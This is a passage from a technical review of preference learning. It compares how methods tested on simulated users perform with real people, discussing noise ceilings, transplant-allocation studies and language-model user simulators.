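Boerstler and colleagues believe that more than random error is involved. They trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and measured how often two models agreed about every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they did the same with an imaginary participant who always follows a fixed list of rules, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer and using the next rule only to break ties. The averages for one type of model, random forests, were:

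| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Fixed rules, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the perfectly consistent rule-follower seems to disagree with itself about 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to fit a model accurately. Real participants agree with themselves 7 to 9 percentage points less often than the rule-follower does, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

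The gap doesn't establish that people's weights changed, because the imaginary participant never makes mistakes. A person with fixed weights and noisy answers would also produce less consistent models. A fairer baseline would be a simulated participant with fixed weights whose answers are as noisy as a real participant's. If its models also agreed about 80% of the time, noise alone could explain the gap.

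People also seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, a result that Boerstler and colleagues call surprising. But the models in the two rows used very different amounts of data, up to 600 answers each for different people and about 60 each for single sessions. With equal data, the difference in agreement would probably be larger.

### Preferences made on the spot

Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them, and psychologists call these constructed preferences. Most people have never wondered whether a CartPole tree should test the cart's position. If asked to choose between two trees, they may work out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind and hold that view from then on. There would then be no earlier weight on that feature to recover, and the questionnaire would have helped create the weight it measured.

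One reply is that people can give inconsistent answers while following the same strategy. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that a participant who chooses differently between the same two patients on different days may be indifferent between them. They add that the patients themselves are not indifferent to the choice, so a system that allocates kidneys should still detect when the person it learned from had no clear preference.

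The near-perfect stability on uncontroversial questions is weak evidence for a core of stable weights. In two of the three questions, one patient was at least as good as the other on every feature, assuming participants favoured longer waits, more working hours and less obesity. With no trade-off to make, participants could keep giving the same answers even if the sizes of their weights changed every day.

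### Data that could tell the explanations apart

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) is about human feedback that is unstable over time. One way to tell whether a person's view has changed or their answers are just noisy is to compare repeated questions within a session with repeats on different days. Suppose two participants each choose patient A 86% of the time. One has fixed weights and makes independent errors, so their answers can vary even within a session. The other forms a new view each morning and keeps it all day, so their answers vary only between days.

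| Participant | Two answers differ, same session | Two answers differ, different sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, noisy answers | 24% | 24% |
| New view each day, no noise | 0% | 24% |

Both participants have the same overall stability, so that number can't distinguish them. The larger kidney study repeated its six questions within sessions as well as between them, so its data allow this comparison. If people changed their minds gradually, disagreement would grow with the time between sessions. People may remember their earlier answers within a session, which would make a noisy participant look like one with a new view each day. Using different questions about the same trade-off would reduce this problem.

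Changes in weights should also affect several answers at once. If a participant cares more about waiting time on Tuesday than on Monday, their answers should shift towards patients who have waited longer in every question where that feature matters. Independent errors would not produce a consistent shift across questions.

Neither comparison can show that a preference was constructed, because weights could also change with mood or after reflection. Testing for construction requires an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign half the users to start with ten comparisons that draw attention to the cart's position, and the other half to start with ten about reward and depth. Both halves would then answer the same questions, and do so again a week later. If everyone has fixed weights and makes only random errors, the two halves should give the same answers on average. If the first half puts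 more weight on position, the opening comparisons have influenced the preference. If the difference persists a week later, those comparisons have changed what the method would recommend, and there was no single set of weights to recover at the start.

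## What happens when a method tested on simulated users is given to real people?

Nobody can calculate weight error or regret for a real person, because both require the person's true weights. Researchers who test a method on people can instead measure how well the learned model predicts new answers (held-out accuracy), how often people give the same answer when asked again (repeat agreement), or whether people prefer the method's final result to an alternative.

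### The noise ceiling

Held-out accuracy can't reach 100% if people contradict themselves. Suppose a person has a fixed preference about every pair, but each answer flips with probability e, independently of the others. A model that predicted every preference correctly would still be wrong about the flipped answers, so its expected accuracy would be 1 − e. Two answers to the same question agree if neither flips or both do, which has probability (1 − e)² + e².

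With e = 0.1, repeated answers agree 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, and a perfect model scores 90%. Repeat agreement is therefore not itself the ceiling. It is lower, because either of the two answers can flip. To get the ceiling from an agreement rate a, one solves for e:

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

This estimate is a little too high when some questions are harder than others. If half the questions have e = 0 and the other half have e = 0.2, the true ceiling is 90%, but repeats agree 84% of the time, so the formula gives 91%. People who remember and repeat their first answer also inflate the estimate.

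If the model matches a share q of the person's true preferences, its expected held-out accuracy is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. That gives the following:

| Share of true preferences the model gets right | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 68% |

The 74% accuracy, which appears twice, could come from a good model of a person who answers inconsistently or a worse model of someone more consistent. The only way to distinguish these cases is to repeat questions to the same person.

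Asking people whether they like the final result avoids this problem, but their answer depends on what they compare it with, and a poor alternative is easy to beat. People may also like a description of their tastes that doesn't predict their choices, as happened in one of the studies below.

### Formulas for 61 students

Virgolin and colleagues tested ML-PIE on a simulated user before giving it to people. The simulated user ranked formulas by the interpretability score from their earlier survey. That score came from 334 people's answers, so it was more realistic than weights made up by an experimenter, but it described an average respondent rather than any one person. For this test, they first trained ML-PIE's neural network on formula size instead of the survey score, so that it didn't start with the simulated user's ranking.

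The test measured how far the network's ranking of 1,000 formulas was from the simulated user's, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the average for a random order. The network learned faster when the questions covered the formulas it was least certain about. Learning from comparisons also worked better than learning from numerical scores, but the comparison version received twice as many answers, on the grounds that a comparison takes less effort than a score.

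The 61 participants were engineering students, who completed 49 runs on a dataset of house prices and 45 on one of credit decisions. Each run took about 10 minutes. Before each answer, the program recorded the network's prediction of which formula the student would pick, and wrong predictions were quite rare. This is a form of held-out accuracy, but the network had already learned the survey score before the student's first answer. Some of its accuracy may therefore reflect what most people find readable rather than what it learned about that student.

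At the end of a run, students saw pairs of formulas with similar accuracy. One came from their own run and the other from a run guided by the survey score or by size alone, but students weren't told which was which. Among the more complex formulas, they preferred the personalised ones to those based on the survey score by a margin of almost 15% for house prices and 10% for credit. They also preferred the personalised ones to those chosen for size by 20% for house prices, but for credit they preferred the ones chosen for size by about 7%. Among simpler formulas, the method made little difference to their preferences.

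Virgolin and colleagues call the overall preference marginal. They suggest size was enough for the credit data because even the most accurate formulas there were fairly simple. The students also didn't know what the variables meant, so they could judge only a formula's shape. A lending expert might have had stronger preferences.

The study also gives a rough idea of how realistic the simulated user was. Virgolin and colleagues had each student's network rank about 9,000 formulas. The average distance was 0.13 between two students' rankings and 0.20 between a student's ranking and the survey score. The students' rankings were therefore closer to one another than to the simulated user's. Some of the similarity between students may come from the shared design of their networks. But the networks had also all started from the survey score, which would have kept them close to it.

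We can't tell from the simulation how much accuracy the method lost with people, because the simulation measured how quickly the network learned a known ranking, while the test with students measured which formulas they liked. The students' runs all used questions about uncertain formulas, so nobody knows whether random questions would have worked as well for them.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

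The transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues allows a closer comparison, because people used the same algorithm as the simulated users, with the same six features and target error of 0.05. The researchers invited members of academic communities to take part, and 26 people finished, more than half of them with doctorates.

Participants answered 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74), close to what the simulations had suggested. But this agreement is little evidence that the method identified their preferences correctly. The number of questions depends mostly on the stopping rule, which can't detect mistaken answers. Every answer narrows the search, whether it is right or wrong, so someone who answered at random would probably finish after a similar number of questions.

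Another 22 people, 46% of those who started, left before finishing. They answered 8.3 questions on average, and the analysis excluded them. A simulated user never gets bored or confused, so no simulation could have predicted this dropout rate. Their leaving probably also affected the other results. If people who needed more questions were more likely to give up, then 39.8 is too low an estimate for everyone who started. Those who stayed may also have been more patient and consistent than those who left.

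After the last question, each participant compared ten more pairs of randomly generated policy results. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers. This figure counts "too close to call" answers as errors unless the model predicts an exact tie, which it almost never does. Excluding those 12 answers, accuracy was 80.0%.

According to the angle formula, weights with an error of 0.05 should have mispredicted about 2% of choices, or perhaps slightly more, since these pairs always involve a trade-off. The observed average was 20%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

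Zilberstein and colleagues also report accuracy with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a prediction counts as wrong only if the model rated the rejected option more than 0.1 above the chosen one.

| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

About two thirds of the errors disappear at a tolerance of 0.1, so most of them involved pairs that the model rated as close. But the 93.6% is higher than ordinary accuracy would be, because no answer can count as an error when the model predicts a gap of less than 0.1. Even a useless model would therefore score well above 50%.

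Participants also differed in how predictable they were. Prediction accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.4 points across participants. With only ten questions each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points. The remaining spread corresponds to real differences between people, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

### Why one prediction in five was wrong

Noise in people's answers, nonlinear preferences, or preferences that changed during the session could each produce an accuracy of 80%.

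Noise could lower the score by affecting the final ten answers, the first 40 answers used to estimate the weights, or both. Suppose the weights were as accurate as promised and only the final ten answers were noisy. A model that is right about 98% of a person's preferences would score 80% if the probability e of flipping an answer were about 0.19. That person would give the same answer to a repeated question only about 70% of the time. But someone who flips 19% of the final answers probably also flipped many of the first 40, and the promised precision assumes they didn't. Noise in the final answers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

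More plausibly, noise affected both the weights and the test. In the simulations with the most noise, the error in the weights was as high as 0.35, which makes about 11% of predictions wrong. If participants also flipped 10% of their final answers, accuracy would be 0.89 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.10, or about 81%. This calculation assumes the two kinds of error are independent, which is only roughly true because both are more common on close pairs. Still, ordinary noise could explain the result without nonlinear or changing preferences.

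The errors are mostly on close pairs, but that doesn't show what caused them. Noisy answers are wrong mostly on close pairs, and so are predictions from slightly wrong weights, whatever made the weights wrong.

A person with a nonlinear preference might, for example, reject any policy with less than 60% survival on the waiting list, whatever its other merits. No set of six weights can express that rule. The comparison with language models partly tested for such preferences, because the models could take the explanations written by 13 participants as input. Zilberstein and colleagues tried three ways of using language models, each with three different models.

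| Predictor | Accuracy on the 13 participants' final answers |
|---|---|
| Learned weights alone | 82.3% |
| Language model with answers and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the learned weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |
| Learned weights for gaps above 0.1, language model otherwise | 74.6% to 77.7% |

The language models that saw the weights were instructed to look for thresholds, strict priorities and trade-offs that the person refused. Seeing the weights improved the predictions of all three models, but none did better than the weights alone. In the last row, the language models decided only the questions where the weights predicted a small gap. The combination still did 5 to 8 points worse than the weights alone, so the weights carried information even about close pairs.

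This is evidence against nonlinear preferences that a person states and a language model can apply. It is weaker evidence against nonlinear preferences in general, because the language models may have been poor at this kind of prediction.

Results from the same 13 participants, who explained their answers, hint that noise mattered. The learned weights predicted 82.3% of their answers, compared with an implied figure of about 69% for the 13 who gave no explanations. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that those who wrote explanations may have been more engaged and more consistent. Writing down a reason might also make people more consistent, or simple preferences might be easier to explain.

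If participants' preferences changed during the session, their early answers should predict the final ten less well than their later answers do. Such a change is quite possible, because participants were learning the trade-offs as they went. It would particularly harm this algorithm, which uses early answers to rule out weights permanently, apart from a small tolerance. Fitting the weights separately to the first and second halves of each session could reveal a change, but each half would contain little data, and the later questions depend on the earlier answers.

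The published accuracies don't separate the three causes, but repeated questions would help. If each of the 26 participants had answered five of their earlier questions again at the end, the 130 repeats would have estimated the average e to within about 2 percentage points. Repeating some questions immediately and others much later would help distinguish noise from change. Nonlinearity would then be the most likely cause of any remaining errors, and fitting a flexible model to the same answers could test for it.

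### A poor prediction can still lead to a good policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and used the result to train a policy for allocating hearts. The two largest average weights were 0.37 on life years gained per donor and 0.28 on survival on the waiting list. On historical data from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility of the best allocation possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

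Another policy in the comparison puts all the weight on one of the six goals, giving each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. Those weights are extremely wrong, but the policy achieved 92%, within three points of the policy trained on the learned weights. Errors in predicting close comparisons may therefore have had little effect here. Averaging people's weights also helps because independent errors partly cancel.

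All these percentages use the learned weights to calculate utility, so they can't reveal an error in those weights. To find out whether the new policy serves people better than the current one, one could show participants unlabeled results from both side by side and ask which they prefer.

### The same experiment on 50 programs and 450 people

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between simulated and real users. It studied choices between films and between responses to moral dilemmas. These options have no short list of features. A text encoder turns each one into 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices are too few to determine a weight for each number.

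Their method finds a shorter list in three steps:

1. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs.
2. It groups the reasons into ten named features. For films these include humour, suspense and emotional depth, and for dilemmas they include privacy and moral integrity.
3. It judges which option in a pair has more of each feature, and a regression finds the direction in the encoder's numbers that best matches these judgements.

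The program then fits ten weights to a person's choices with a penalised Bradley–Terry model. It can also ask for feedback after each choice by displaying three guesses about the person's preferences, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version the person keeps or removes each guess, and in another they can also move it along a five-level scale. The program uses this feedback as an initial estimate of the weights.

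Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the procedure on 450 people for the dilemmas and 449 for the films, with about 150 in each version. They also tested it on 50 synthetic participants per version. Each synthetic participant's preferences depended on two or three of the ten features, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2. Its feedback was accurate except for a 10% chance of error on each guess, so the simulation matched the method's assumptions.

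The table shows how many percentage points each component added to accuracy, measured by fitting the weights to all but one choice and predicting the one left out. The program used the same settings for the simulated and the real participants.

| Component | Dilemmas, simulated | Dilemmas, people | Films, simulated | Films, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten discovered features instead of ten random directions | +6.5 | +7.3 | +9.6 | +4.6 |
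| Keep-or-remove feedback | +3.7 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Five-level feedback | +5.7 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

The discovered features clearly beat random directions for both simulated and real users, which was the largest effect. But the simulation overestimated the benefit of feedback in all four cases, by a factor of two or more. With these settings, only keep-or-remove feedback on the dilemmas produced a statistically significant improvement for real users.

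Smaller differences didn't carry over either. In the simulation, five-level feedback worked better than keep-or-remove feedback for the dilemmas, but with people it worked slightly worse. The simulation also suggested that the discovered features would help more with films than with dilemmas, but with people the opposite happened. These reversals could be due to chance, since the study wasn't designed to test them, but they are a reason not to choose between similar methods based on a simulation.

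Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that real people may systematically overstate or understate some of their preferences when they give feedback. The simulated participants' errors were random, so they tended to average out.

The settings also affected the results, because the program gave the feedback more influence over the weights than was best for predicting people's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues later chose new settings, using some participants to select them and others to test them. The gain from keep-or-remove feedback on the dilemmas then rose from 1.8 points to 4.5, and the gain from five-level feedback on films rose from 0.5 to 2.6. The simulations had used the original settings, so they did not show that these were poor. For a new kind of choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot study with about 50 people to set the influence of the feedback.

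### Liking a summary that predicts no better

Participants in the feedback versions also compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their feedback and one that used only their choices. In both domains, they preferred the summary that used their feedback. The preference was strongest for films, where feedback had improved accuracy least. Keep-or-remove feedback on films raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, or lowered it by 0.7 with the later settings, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summary.

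One likely reason is that participants had already approved many of the statements behind the summary. A summary built from statements a person has endorsed will look right to that person even if it doesn't help predict which film they would pick. People might also value things about themselves that their choices in an experiment don't show, in which case the summary could be right and the choices misleading. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

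Anyone who lets users check a learned set of weights faces the same problem. A user's saying "yes, that's me" to the weights on reward and depth is some evidence that they are right, but it would be safer to also have the user choose between a few more trees.

### Ratings from eight people

Researchers can also use simulations to choose between learning methods. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) tested whether such a choice still holds for people, using ratings of single runs instead of comparisons between policies. They cite a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on anyone other than their authors.

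Their method, R4, learns a reward function from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good":

1. Pick one run at random from each rating class.
2. Calculate the total reward that the current reward function gives each run.
3. Rank the runs by these totals, using a smooth approximation to ranking so that gradient-based training works.
4. Adjust the reward function to reduce the squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

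An earlier method, RbRL, assigns each class a range of total reward and pushes every run in the class towards the middle of that range. R4 only requires the classes to be in the right order.

In the simulations, the program rated each run by the interval its true total reward fell into, and the researchers took equal numbers of runs from every class. Agents trained on R4's rewards learned faster or ended with higher scores than agents trained on RbRL's in all three tasks. Eight people then gave 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks. Seven rated a robot arm and six rated a hopping robot.

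The human ratings were quite different from the simulated ones. Participants could choose how many classes to use, and used between 4 and 12. Some classes contained only one run. People also often gave different ratings to runs with similar true reward, which the simulated raters rarely did. Even so, R4 beat RbRL in both tasks. Kharyal and colleagues also report only a small difference in performance between R4 trained on human ratings and on simulated ones.

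The ranking of the two methods therefore stayed the same despite a considerable change in the data. A plausible reason is that RbRL depends on where the boundaries between classes lie, which varies from person to person, while R4 uses only the order of the classes. A simulation can be a good guide when the better method wins because it assumes less about the user.

The study is small, however, and it scored the agents by the tasks' built-in reward. If a participant preferred a smoother but slower hop, an agent that learned this preference would score lower. The results show that people's ratings were good enough to teach the intended task, but not necessarily that the agents learned what each person wanted.

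Bewley and Lecue's tree-shaped rewards could also be learned from few answers, with both synthetic and human feedback. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when moving from synthetic to human feedback.

### Giving people a goal

The delivery-van experiment fell between testing on a simulated user and testing on a person with unknown preferences, because the experimenters assigned the goal and people supplied the answers.

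Assigning participants a goal lets the experimenter separate their errors from the method's. Suppose participants have to choose trees according to a given formula, and 85% of their answers follow it, so e = 0.15. Suppose the learned weights also differ from the formula by 10 degrees, which makes about 6% of predictions wrong. Held-out accuracy would be about 81%, and the experimenter would know that most of the shortfall came from the answers, not the weights. In the transplant study, an accuracy of 80% couldn't be divided up this way.

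The errors themselves are useful too, because they could provide the realistic error pattern that simulated users of trees still need.

The program in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) displays many videos of a simulated robot, with similar movements placed close together. The user selects two groups and states which comes closer to the desired behaviour. If the experimenter has specified that behaviour, each answer is right or wrong regardless of the user's own taste.

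In simulations of six robotics tasks, policies trained on group comparisons earned 69.34% more reward than policies trained on ordinary pairs. In an evaluation with experts, the group interface collected 86.7% more preferences. The first figure measures the quality of the final policy, while the second measures how much feedback people can give. 86.7% more preferences don't necessarily provide 86.7% more information, because a single decision about two groups produces several preferences. If the expert misjudges a group, several of them could be wrong together.

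Assigned goals also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding out whether people's own preferences depend on the listed features, or whether they have settled preferences at all. A participant who follows a linear formula will appear to have linear preferences, and a participant with instructions has no reason to change their mind halfway through. The design can show only whether people can express a known preference by comparing trees.

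### Which results carried over

Of the results, the number of questions carried over best from simulated users to real people, at least among those who finished the transplant study. It is also the least informative result, because it depends largely on the algorithm. Before relying on such a number, one would want to know how many people gave up and how well the weights predicted the answers of those who finished.

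In the two studies that tested the same comparison on both simulated and real users, large differences between methods carried over. R4 beat RbRL, and discovered features beat random directions, with both kinds of user. Small differences did not carry over reliably. Some rankings haven't been tested on real users. Zilberstein and colleagues chose their two-phase algorithm over binary search partly because it coped better with simulated noise, but their participants used only the two-phase algorithm. Testing whether it also copes better with human noise would require assigning some participants to binary search and comparing held-out accuracy.

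Where the studies allow a check, accuracy was lower with real people than with simulated users. The learned weights in the transplant study were wrong on 20% of real people's choices, compared with 2% for simulated users, and feedback helped people less than it had helped simulated participants. PASTEL's high alignment scores are therefore better evidence of how well its search works when the user model is correct than of how well it will work for real users. Its clear lead over a method that ignores preferences is more likely to hold up, provided that people care about the features PASTEL measures.

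## Can language models or simulators trained on human data stand in for people?

A formula-based simulated user contains only what the experimenter wrote into it about people. Researchers have tried replacing it with either a large language model that plays the user or a statistical model fitted to choices people have already made. Both draw on much more information about human behaviour than a formula's list of weights, but researchers still have to check them against people.

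### Where the truth comes from

A language model can play a user whose tastes the researcher has written down. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, do this to test CLIPR, a method that asks a user questions and turns the answers into written rules about, say, which drinks to serve. Claude Opus 4.6 answers the questions from a fixed profile and is told not to invent other preferences. In one set of tasks, the profile ranks Coke above Pepsi and Pepsi above Sprite. The same profile determines the right action in every test, so the researchers know the user's preferences exactly, as they would with a set of weights θ, and the language model affects only how the user words the answers. Hyk and Saisubramanian point out that this measures whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profiles resemble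 real people's preferences.

They also tested CLIPR and two rival methods on 30 people, using kitchen tasks modelled on one of the simulated sets. CLIPR was the most accurate with both simulated users and people, at 83.3% in the simulation and 84.0% with people on familiar tasks. CIPHER, which learns from corrections, beat GATE, which rereads the whole conversation before each decision, by at least 7 points in the simulation, but GATE beat CIPHER by 8 points with people. The tasks and the number of questions also differed between the two tests, so this reversal may not be due to replacing simulated users with people.

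A language model can play a particular real person. The researcher gives it that person's age, job and stated values, then compares its answers with the person's own. The researcher treats the person's answers as correct, even when they contain mistakes.

A choice model fitted to human data doesn't need a written profile. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, built one for YouTube Music, which asks new users to pick artists they like. Users' true tastes can't be observed, so the researchers used the artists that past users listened to most in their first weeks as a proxy. They trained one neural network to generate new users with realistic tastes, and another to predict when such users select an artist, skip one or quit. The proxy is partly circular, because the artists a user picks affect what the service recommends, and so what the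 user listens to. Hsu and colleagues expect this effect to shrink over longer periods, as users search for music themselves.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who compare two responses from a language model. The simulator scores each response with a reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then draws a choice from the Bradley–Terry model. The scores serve as the users' true preferences. They depend only on the prompt and the responses, not on who is choosing, so every simulated user has the same tastes. With this simulator, an algorithm that picked informative questions needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match a standard method that used 200,000. But the same simulator also scored the results, so the experiment shows how quickly the algorithm learns to satisfy the reward model, which people might not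 agree with.

### Forecasting an average

Hsu and colleagues trained their simulator on data from an old rule for choosing which artists to show, then used it to forecast the effect of a new rule. They also tried the new rule on real users and later launched it, so they could compare the forecast with what happened.

| | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
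| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% | −1.02% |
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% | −1.25% |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% | −0.78% |

The simulation came closer to the launch figures than the live experiment did, but the 95% confidence intervals for artists selected include zero in all three rows, so the new rule may not have changed selections. Simulating more users narrows the interval around the simulated figure but doesn't correct errors in the user model. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the forecast depends on the new rule not being radically different from the rules that produced the training data.

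In another test, the simulation ranked three settings in the same order as a large live experiment, but only one of three smaller live experiments did. The differences were well within the margin of error, and a random ordering would have matched the large experiment's one time in six.

This is useful evidence for a company that wants to know how a change will affect its users overall. It can't show whether the simulator simulates any one person accurately, because none of the 200,000 synthetic users corresponds to a real one.

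### Simulated twins of real people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a model: an unmodified one, one given a description of the person, one fine-tuned (trained further) on many people's ratings together, and one fine-tuned to use that person's own earlier ratings. Participants ranked the four versions, without knowing which was which, after each of four rounds of conversation on different subjects.

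GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using the person's demographic details, values and description of how an AI should behave. In the judgement condition, it read the person's four conversations and ranked them. In the dynamic condition, it held its own conversations and then ranked the models. The comparison covers 1,855 rounds from 497 people.

| | Correlation with people's overall ranking | Agreement with individual rankings (τ) | Same first choice |
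|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judgement condition | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, dynamic condition | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. Four models make six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. A τ of 0.22 means that GPT-4o ordered about 61% of pairs the same way as the person, and a τ of 0.11 means about 56%. The last row of the table compares each person's ranking with the scores out of 100 they gave the same conversations, which agreed on about 79% of pairs.

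The correlations for the overall ranking look almost perfect, but they are calculated from only four models. The ranking from the judgement condition also had the top two models in the wrong order.

A rough calculation makes the individual results look even weaker. Kirk and colleagues report how the odds of coming first differed between models, and those odds imply that people put the individually fine-tuned version first about 33% of the time. A program that always named that version would match people's first choices about as often as GPT-4o did in the dynamic condition, without using any information about them. If whole rankings follow the same odds, giving everyone the same ranking would score a τ of about 0.22, as high as GPT-4o's score in the judgement condition. However, GPT-4o named the right favourite more often in the judgement condition, so a person's conversations gave it some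 information about their choice.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the dynamic condition, because GPT-4o ranked different conversations from the ones the person had. A person who talked to the same four models twice might also rank them differently. Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator as widely used but relatively naive, so more advanced simulators may do better.

### Why an average can be right when individuals are wrong

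Some errors cancel out over many people. In the dynamic condition, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first at the top 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so every model benefited equally from being listed first, which preserved the overall ranking. A single user might answer only 20 questions in a session, and the order of the options could then easily favour some features over others by chance.

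A simulator can also get the average right by giving everyone the average taste. In the earlier example with two features, w is the weight on reward and 1 − w is the weight on simplicity. Suppose half the users have w = 0.8, half have w = 0.2, and the simulator gives everyone w = 0.5. The average weight is right, but the simulated weight vector is 31 degrees away from each user's. The simulator would choose tree B for everyone, although users with w = 0.8 would be better off with tree C, which gives them a utility of 0.924 instead of 0.880.

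Kirk and colleagues found that messages from different simulated users were much more alike than messages from different people, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. This similarity matters for testing as well as for prediction. If simulated users are too alike, a method that ignores their answers and recommends the most popular tree to everyone will score well.

Average weights from a simulator are a poor substitute for a new user's own answers, but they could still be a good starting guess θ₀, because the user's answers can then correct it.

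### Customers who are too easy to please

Simulators' averages can be wrong too. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. They gave 31 language-model simulators the same tasks and agent.

The study's realism index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four compare how simulated and real customers behave in conversation, such as how polite they are and how much information they give at once. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The behaviour scores compare averages over all the conversations, so a simulator could do well on them without resembling any one person.

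The simulated customers were often too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks for people but up to 77.8% for simulators. A company that relied on the simulated figure would overestimate its agent's performance, even if the simulator ranked several agents correctly.

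Zhou and colleagues summarise the simulated feedback as uniformly more positive than people's, but their detailed results for GPT-5.1 are more mixed. It rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and expressed more willingness to use it again, but was slightly less likely to report that the agent had completed the task. Subtracting the same amount from every simulated rating therefore wouldn't make the ratings match people's.

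A better language model doesn't reliably make a better simulator, and it's hard to fix a simulator's behaviour with instructions. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5-mini to address the differences they had found. Some behaviours became more realistic, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks they tried.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared how 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with assistants. The simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people tended to work step by step. The people talked to a wider range of assistants than the simulated users, which may explain part of the difference. If the difference is real, simulated users could miss what people learn about their own preferences while planning.

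### What a simulator does to the system trained on it

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compare simulators by training a copy of the same small assistant with each one, keeping everything else fixed, and asking people which assistant they prefer. One simulator is a language model told to play a user. Another is the same model fine-tuned on messages that real users sent to chatbots.

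In the study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the assistant named first |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% |

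Training the assistant with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to people. But when the assistant talked to that same simulator, training raised its score from language-model judges from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 in the same test, so the two assistants would have seemed equally good to anyone who tested them only with the role-playing simulator. PASTEL's tests have the same weakness, because its simulated users follow the model that PASTEL fits.

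The difference appeared when an assistant was tested with a simulator it had not trained with. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Researchers could easily run the same kind of check for preference learning by training on one type of simulated user and testing on several others.

Simulators trained on human data can still be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour. These scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low agent success rates with these simulators to the simulators' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions. Fine-tuning on human data may help mainly when the new task resembles the conversations in the data.

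### From conversations to trees

All these studies concern conversation, recommendation or household requests. None involved people or simulated users choosing between policies or decision trees, so we can't use their figures to judge how well a simulator would predict such choices.

Language models may be poor substitutes for people when judging decision trees. A person may dislike a deep tree because it is tiring to read or badly drawn, but a language model that receives the tree as text has no access to the drawing. The model may also make different mistakes from a person when working out what the tree does. Few people have written down how they feel about tree depth, so a personal profile may contain nothing relevant. In the heart-transplant study, language models given people's earlier answers and explanations predicted new choices less well than a model with six fitted weights.

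A twin study of trees would be fairly simple to run. Fifty people could each answer 30 comparisons, and a language model could predict each person's last ten answers from their profile and first 20 answers. The researchers should compare its accuracy with that of weights fitted to the same 20 answers and that of always predicting the most common choice. Repeating some questions would let them estimate the noise ceiling.

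### Correcting simulated answers with a few real ones

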